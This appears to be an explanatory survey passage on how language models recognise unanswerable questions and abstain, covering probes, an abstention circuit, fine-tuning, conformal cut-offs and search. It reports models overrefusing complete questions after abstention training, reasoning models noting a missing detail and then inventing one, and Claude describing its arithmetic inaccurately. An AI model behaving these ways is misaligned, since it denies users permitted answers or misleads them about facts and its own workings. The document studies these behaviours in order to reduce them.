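Someone who doesn't know where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can still say "somewhere in Australia" and be right. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether models fall back on such general answers when a name is unfamiliar. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as they can without making claims they have no grounds for.

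They used the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. The models were all trained on the same public collection of text, so the researchers could search it for each name. In samples from each type of question, the typical real name appeared between about 100 and 2,000 times, and the typical invented name at most twice.

A probe could tell real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in every model with more than 2 billion weights. A second probe could tell, just before the answer began, whether the model was about to give a specific answer or a general one. But the models overwhelmingly gave specific answers for both real and invented names. The larger models also assigned a higher probability to a wrong specific answer than to a correct general one. Smaller models did the opposite, perhaps only because the general answer uses more common words.

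Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models have the information they need for a cautious answer but no policy for using it. The lack of a policy is not very surprising, because nobody had trained the Pythia models to hold conversations or admit ignorance. They continue text, and an encyclopedia article that begins "Allan Peiper was born in" nearly always continues with a place. The result shows that an internal signal of familiarity develops without training in honesty, but we can't conclude from it that a current chat model would ignore that signal.

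### The commit–abstain circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) provides stronger evidence about chat models. It studied ten, with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The question sets included questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which is missing. Each set also had answerable questions.

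Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible beginning a score. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin:

margin = best score for beginning an answer − best score for beginning an abstention

If "The answer is" scores 12 and "Unsure" scores 9, the margin is 3 and the model should answer. If the margin is negative, it should abstain. The sign of the margin predicted what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

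The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was often not low enough, staying at zero or above for 11% to 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

To find out where the margin comes from, the researchers put an adjustable gate, like a dimmer switch, on each of the model's components. A program set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. It also pushed every gate towards open in one run and towards closed in another. The components that mattered, about 5% of the total in a typical model, were those whose gates resisted the push.

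Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. On a typical unanswerable question, support for answering grew through the first 80% of the layers. The late components then reduced it, sometimes by too little to change the outcome.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by amplifying the output of each group up to threefold:

| | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions |
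|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answer-promoting components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Both groups clearly affect the decision. But amplifying either group only exchanged one kind of error for the other, as moving a cut-off would, and the two error rates add up to about the same in every row. Amplifying the answer-promoting components ten times or more almost eliminated needless abstentions. Even with the abstention-promoting components amplified a thousand times, however, the models still answered many unanswerable questions.

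Reading the components was more useful than amplifying them. A small classifier that took their contributions as input chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models themselves, and cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. It also outperformed all the models on two sets of questions it had not been trained on. A similar classifier that read randomly chosen components did no better than the models, so the choice of components matters. However, a rival method that reads all the activations at selected words chose correctly about 79% of the time, so most of the gain was available without finding the circuit.

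Removing the answer-promoting components made the models answer more often, not less. Almost 32% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering, and only about 3% changed the other way. Besides promoting answers, these components seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, so removing them damages its judgement instead of making it more cautious.

This account also differs from Anthropic's, in which Claude declines by default and familiarity makes it answer. Developers train their models differently, so each account may be right about the models it covers. The methods also differ, since Anthropic traced a few prompts in detail while Nguyen and colleagues averaged over thousands of questions.

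Nguyen and colleagues limit their claims to unanswerable questions. Their classifier might stop a model from calculating a dose for a dog whose weight isn't given. But there is no obvious reason it would react to "What is the capital of Australia?", an answerable question that the Sydney system gets wrong.

### Self-knowledge, or a sense of what is hard?

A probe that predicts a model's mistakes might be detecting a failed attempt to retrieve a fact, which would leave a trace only in that model, or it might be detecting that the question looks hard. Difficulty can often be guessed from the question alone, as when a quiz host who has never met a contestant guesses that she will struggle to name a medieval Bulgarian tsar.

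*Masked by Consensus* (2026) calls the first kind of information *privileged knowledge* and describes a test for it. Researchers train two probes to predict whether a model will answer questions correctly. One probe uses that model's activations, and the other uses a different model's activations on the same questions. If the first probe does better, the first model's activations contain information that the other model's lack.

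This comparison can miss privileged knowledge, because models that learned from similar web pages tend to get the same questions right. If two models agree on 95 questions out of 100, only the other five can reveal a difference. Kadavath and colleagues looked only at questions on which the models disagreed, and did find a small difference.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), provide evidence that most of the signal is not private to the model. They found that asking models for their confidence was not good enough, but that training on about a thousand graded answers produced useful estimates. Many models could then estimate the chance that a different model was right, which they should not be able to do if such estimates required a model to consult its own memory. The result is still consistent with a smaller private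 part, like the one Kadavath and colleagues measured.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found support for both views in a model that passes text through the same layers several times. Features of the question predicted whether the model would get it right about as well as the model's internal state did, which supports the view that the internal state mainly reflects how hard the question is. But when the model answered the same question twice, its internal state still helped to tell the better answer from the worse one. Difficulty cannot explain this, since the question was the same both times.

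The wording of the two answers might explain this, because one may sound more hesitant than the other. The study therefore also looked at answers that had not stated a conclusion in their first 48 tokens. A probe reading the internal state up to that point predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76. That figure is not very precise, because the group contained only 45 wrong answers, and someone reading the partial reasoning might have noticed some of the same signs.

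The known-name features do not settle the dispute either. The features that mark "Michael Jordan" as familiar are private to a model in the sense that they come from its own training, but practically every model recognises his name, so another model's features would give almost the same warning. A better test would use people who appear in only one model's training data.

Researchers can also test introspection by adding the pattern for a known concept directly to a model's activations and then asking the model about its internal state. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, models sometimes noticed that something had been added and correctly named the concept. The concept was not in the text, so they could not have worked it out by reading the question. This is good evidence that models have some access to their own activations. However, noticing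 an added pattern is different from noticing that a fact is absent.

Models can also describe their own workings wrongly. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one part of it estimates the total while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1, as taught in school. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. When Claude explains why it is sure of a date, it could likewise be repeating the kind of explanation people give rather than describing its own process.

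Current evidence suggests that models have a little privileged knowledge and a good deal of skill at judging how hard questions are. If so, a company that cannot see inside a commercial model could have a second, open model estimate when the first is likely to be wrong. This should work well for general knowledge but badly if, say, a law firm has trained the first model on its own files. The second model would judge every question about those files to be hard, so it could not tell which ones the first had learned to answer.

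## Making a system stop, ask, look up or wait

Suppose a detector warns that "1911" is probably the wrong year for the museum's opening. The warning helps the user only if the system acts on it, such as by declining to answer or checking the museum's website. Developers can train the model to do this itself or add a rule outside the model that withholds doubtful answers.

### Training on examples of "I am unsure"

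*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers commonly use it to teach models to answer questions, with an answer in every example. In *R-Tuning* (2023), Hanning Zhang, Shizhe Diao and colleagues pointed out that this also teaches a model to answer when it doesn't know. They proposed a different set of examples:

1. The model answers every question in the training set.
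2. A program compares its answers with the official ones.
3. The developers add "I am sure" to the examples it got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong.
4. They fine-tune the model on the result.

The examples suit only the model that produced them. A developer who reused them for a larger model would train it to express doubt about facts it can state correctly.

Reinforcement learning can reward accurate confidence directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence with each answer, and subtract the Brier score from the usual point for being right:

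reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and states 100% confidence, it scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 on average. If it states 70%, it scores 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49, the highest average it can get. A model that states its true chance *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, so its score still rises as its answers become more accurate. It can't do well by giving wrong answers at 0% confidence, because they score 0. Someone still has to choose the confidence below which the system declines to answer.

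Other researchers try to prevent overconfidence from developing. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that networks are better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning and grow overconfident later. Its method keeps a model's predictions close to those of an earlier, less certain version of the model. This improved calibration in image classifiers and in language models from the Llama and Qwen families.

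A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, intervenes even earlier. In *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026), they describe first training a new network on random noise with random labels, before showing it any real data. There is nothing to learn from noise, so the network's confidence falls to chance level, or about 10% for each of ten categories. When real training begins, confidence can then rise along with accuracy. The idea is neat, but a network that classifies images is very different from a chat system that has to decline a question about a pharmacy.

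### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Models that reason in writing sometimes write that a detail is missing and then make one up. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving two open reasoning models incomplete questions in maths, history, science and medicine. A language model then judged whether each reply identified the problem and whether it ended in an abstention. The DeepSeek model identified the problem in 45% of its replies but abstained in only 19%.

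*Judge-Then-Solve* makes the model judge whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it. In one problem, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The model first lists the given facts and checks whether they are enough. They aren't, because the problem doesn't include the number of slices in the whole pizza. The model therefore writes "unanswerable", stops reasoning and tells the user what is missing. If the verdict is "answerable", it solves the problem.

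The model first learns this format from 1,091 examples. Reinforcement learning then gives it one point for keeping to the format and one for acting in line with its verdict, and adds or subtracts up to one point for the outcome. These are the totals for a model that does both, ignoring a small adjustment for length:

| What the model does | Information missing | Information complete |
|---|---|---|
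| Abstains | 3 | 1 |
| Gives the right answer | not possible | 3 |
| Gives any other answer | 2 | 2 |

When a question includes all the necessary information, the training rewards a wrong answer more than an abstention. A model therefore learns to stop when the question is missing information, but to guess when the question is complete and it doesn't know the answer. This should help with the cinema tickets, but it might make a model more likely to invent the bicycle repairer's birthday.

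On incomplete questions, the results were as follows:

| | DeepSeek noticed | DeepSeek abstained | Qwen noticed | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Told to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Rewarded only for the outcome | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

(The paper gives Qwen's 69.4% as 77.8% in another place.)

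After the full training, both models abstained more than 99% of the time when they noticed a problem. The overall abstention rates are better evidence than this figure, because the format makes noticing a problem and declining to answer almost the same step. DeepSeek's rate rose from 19% to 88%. But Qwen got most of its improvement from an instruction alone, and even after training it answered more than a quarter of the incomplete questions, nearly always because it had not noticed the problem. A company should therefore try the instruction before paying for the training. Gu and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

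### Needless refusals

Before the training, both models answered every complete question. Afterwards, DeepSeek declined 7.6% of them and Qwen 5.3%. The share of right answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

The true loss may be larger. One version of Qwen, trained on examples of the format but without reinforcement learning, answered only 76.8% of the complete questions, yet its reported accuracy was 89.0%, which is possible only if accuracy excludes the questions it declined. If the same applies to the final models, DeepSeek's share of all complete questions answered correctly fell from about 92% to about 80%. The 76.8% figure also shows how easily training on examples of declining can make a model too cautious.

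The training is more worthwhile the more often users leave something out. Suppose people ask DeepSeek 1,000 questions, of which 50 are incomplete. The training would prevent about 35 unsupported answers but cause about 72 needless refusals. If 300 are incomplete, it would prevent about 210 unsupported answers and cause about 53 needless refusals. Doctors' questions about patients may well be closer to the second case, since people often forget to mention a symptom or a medicine.

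Caution may also fail to carry over to new subjects, as happened when Kadavath and colleagues used trivia to train a model to predict its own success. Gu and colleagues trained mostly on maths and rightly tested on other subjects too. But their main results combine all the subjects, so good results in maths could hide poor ones in medicine.

### A cut-off with a guarantee

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, also warn that retraining can generalise poorly and make models too cautious. Their alternative, *conformal abstention*, leaves the model unchanged and withholds any answer whose confidence is below a cut-off. The developer sets the cut-off using *held-out* questions, which have known answers and were not used in training.

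Such a cut-off can come with a guarantee. Suppose a developer collects 19 held-out questions that the model answered wrongly and ranks them by the model's confidence. She sets the cut-off at the second-highest confidence, and the system answers only if its confidence is above the cut-off.

Suppose the model then gets a new question wrong, and the question is of the same kind as the other 19. Its confidence is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It passes the cut-off only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening. The system therefore stops 90% of wrong answers on average, even if the model is badly calibrated. With 199 wrong answers, the developer would use the 20th-highest confidence as the cut-off. The guarantee would be the same, but the actual rate would depend less on which wrong answers happened to be in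 the sample.

The guarantee limits the share of wrong answers that pass the cut-off to about 10%, but more than 10% of the answers users see can still be wrong. Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 400 wrong. About 40 wrong answers pass. If the model's confidence is informative, perhaps 300 right answers pass too, and 12% of the answers users see are wrong. If its confidence is no better than chance, only 60 right answers pass, and 40% are wrong. The guarantee holds in both cases, but the second system is nearly useless because it withholds most of the right answers without lowering the error rate.

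Xu and colleagues therefore aim for a minimum share of right answers among those the system gives. The developer first chooses what share of questions the system should answer, say half. Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 held-out questions right, including 45 of the 50 it is most confident about. About 90% of the answers it gives should then be right, and their formula puts the minimum slightly lower, at about 87%. But the formula treats the model's overall accuracy of 60% as exact, and an estimate from 100 questions can be off by about 10 percentage points either way, so the 87% is closer to a good estimate than a strict guarantee.

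In tests, small models averaged 75% right on the questions they answered. This depended partly on a new confidence score that uses the model's internal state, including how strongly the layers thought to store facts influence each word. On six sets of questions, the score's AUROC for one model was between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a score based on the model's output probabilities. But a developer has to train the new score on graded answers, so, like a probe, it could have trouble with new subjects.

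### When the questions change in kind

The ranking argument holds only if the new question is *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that nothing would distinguish it if all 20 were shuffled. Suppose the developer used questions about large museums, but customers then ask about clauses in their rental contracts. The model might be 95% confident in every wrong answer about contracts, while only one of its 19 wrong answers about museums reached that level. Every wrong answer about contracts would pass, and nothing in the system would show that the guarantee no longer holds.

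The guarantee can also hide differences between subjects. A system that lets through 10% of wrong answers overall might let through 2% in history and 40% in law. Nor does the guarantee protect against firm false beliefs, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", because answers based on them are the most likely to be above the cut-off.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, point out that real users' questions rarely meet this condition. They use a similar ranking to decide when a model should stop reasoning. Every 250 tokens, a program checks how often phrases such as "impossible to determine" and "without the details" have appeared in the model's written reasoning. It stops the model if they are more frequent than in nearly all its reasoning on complete questions. The system can then ask the user for the missing detail.

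The developer needs only complete questions to set this cut-off, which helps because nobody can foresee every way users will leave something out. The rule also works with a commercial model, as long as its written reasoning is visible. It guarantees a limit on how often the system interrupts a complete question, say 5%, but gives no guarantee about wrong answers. Xie, Wang and colleagues tested it on deliberately different questions from those used to set the cut-off, and they report that it still saved effort on defective questions, especially in maths. This result is evidence about the changes they tried, but the guarantee still doesn't apply to those changes.

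### What a search can and cannot supply

Web search can supply recent or obscure facts, and it roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate in HalluHard. But it can make matters worse when a question has no answer.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions were about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some left out a detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). With search, the models got 68.8% of the answerable questions right on average, up from 55.5%, but abstained on only 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

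Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3, whose abstention rate fell from 61% to 28%. The rates of the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. So for most models, search greatly improved the answers but slightly reduced abstention. It also roughly doubled the computing needed for each correct response. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

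More searching didn't solve the problem. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, most of the improvement in its answers came from the first search, and they stopped improving after about the seventh. The model abstained less and less as the search limit rose.

Search results can mislead a model because people mostly write about what they know. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models found for unanswerable questions gave any sign that there was no answer. The models abstained about 90% of the time or more when every document gave such a sign, but less than 20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer. The documents may not have caused this difference, since a question that turns up many admissions of ignorance may be obviously unanswerable anyway. Adding ten artificial documents per question that indicated there was no answer raised abstention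 by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search engine seldom ranked them high enough.

Instructions worked better. Telling six of the models they could abstain raised their average abstention rate from 50% to 60%, and showing them examples raised it to 63%. Either way, they lost less than two points of accuracy on answerable questions. GPT-4o mini was less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question when it followed a series of answerable ones, so it may be worth asking an important question in a new chat.

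### Matching the action to the reason

None of these methods tells the system what to do after it stops. That depends on why the answer is missing:

| Why the answer is missing | What to do | What to tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| The question leaves out a detail | Ask the user | Which detail, and what is true whatever it turns out to be |
| The premise is false | Correct it | What is true instead |
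| The answer is on record, or may have changed | Look it up | The source and its date |
| Only certain people know | Consult one of them | Who is likely to know |
| Nobody has checked, but somebody could | Run an experiment | What to test and how long it will take |
| It depends on the future, and the decision cannot wait | Give a dated forecast | The probability, the date and the reasons |
| It depends on the future, and the decision can wait | Wait | When and where the result will appear |
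| A proof rules out an answer | Say that no answer can be had | Which narrower question has one |

A forecast needs a date because it becomes outdated. Someone who reads "70% likely, as of 3 March" in June will know to ask again. The date also lets people score the forecast once the result is known.

One question may call for several actions. If a gardener asks whether a plant will survive the winter, the system may first need to ask where she lives. It can then look up how much frost the plant tolerates and forecast how cold the winter will be. Asking first makes sense because she can answer in a few seconds, and a search without her location could find advice for the wrong climate.

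### When is a six-month wait worthwhile?

Whether to act on a forecast or wait for a result depends on what the result could change. The *value of information* is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if it were made with the information.

Suppose a bakery's oven breaks and the owner rents one while she chooses a replacement. She can buy a proven model or a new, more efficient one. Compared with the proven model, the new one will save her £20,000 if it lasts but cost her £10,000 if it fails early. She thinks it has a 60% chance of lasting. For £400, a laboratory can find out for certain by running the new model continuously for six months.

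- If she buys the new model now, she gains 0.6 × £20,000 − 0.4 × £10,000 = £8,000 on average. The proven model gains her nothing by comparison, so the new one is the better choice without a test.
- If she waits for the test, she buys the new model only if it lasts. She gains 0.6 × £20,000 = £12,000 on average, before costs.

The information is therefore worth £4,000, or £3,600 after paying for the test, which is £600 a month over six months. If the rented oven costs less than that, she should wait. If it costs more, she should buy the new model now, although there is a 40% chance she will regret it.

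A quicker test can be better even if it is less reliable. Suppose a two-week test also costs £400 and gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether or not the oven would last. If she buys the new model only when it passes, she gains 0.6 × 0.9 × £20,000 − 0.4 × 0.1 × £10,000 = £10,400 on average, before costs. If rent is £500 a month, her three choices compare as follows:

| | Gain before costs | Test | Rent | Average gain |
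|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the new model now | £8,000 | £0 | £0 | £8,000 |
| Two-week test | £10,400 | £400 | £250 | £9,750 |
| Six-month test | £12,000 | £400 | £3,000 | £8,600 |

The quick test is better if it really is right 90% of the time. The only way to know is to compare its results with how long ovens actually last, as with the surrogate measures doctors use.

Overconfidence can lead her to skip a useful test. Suppose an AI system tells her that the new oven is 95% likely to last. The six-month test would then seem worth only £500, or £100 after its cost, so she would buy at once even if the rent were only £20 a month. If the true chance is 60%, she has given up a test worth £3,600 to save £120 in rent. A well-calibrated estimate of 60% would have helped her more than a confident recommendation, even though both favour the same oven.

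### Good replies to the four questions

"I don't know" would be a true reply to all four earlier questions, but the user also needs to know what to do next.

If asked for the bicycle repairer's birthday, the system could reply: "I don't know her birthday, and any date I gave you would be a guess. She or someone close to her could tell you. You could also check the civil registry, if its records are open to the public." If the system has searched the web, it should say so. It should not pass on the birthday of someone with the same name unless the trade and town match too.

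In the cinema ticket example, the system could reply, "How many of the five are children? The total is £60 less £5 for each child, so it will be between £35 and £60." The user can then work out the price without asking again.

The question about the new drug needs a longer reply, such as: "Nobody can know the ten-year effect yet, because nobody has taken the drug for that long. I searched this morning, and the longest trial I found lasted 18 months. Judging from similar drugs, I think it is about 65% likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack. Longer trials could change that estimate, so it is worth checking again when their results are published." These figures are invented, but a real reply should have the same parts. The user can see which statements come from a source and which is a forecast. A patient who has to choose a treatment this week can't wait ten years, so she and her doctor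 need the forecast as well as the warning.

If a user asks for a method that tells whether any given program will ever stop, the system can answer, "No such method exists. There is a proof of this, so a faster computer or more research won't change it. If you have a particular program in mind, I can look for a reason why it must stop or must run for ever, or run it with a time limit." The system should say that it doesn't know whether the program stops if it finds no such reason and the program is still running at the time limit.
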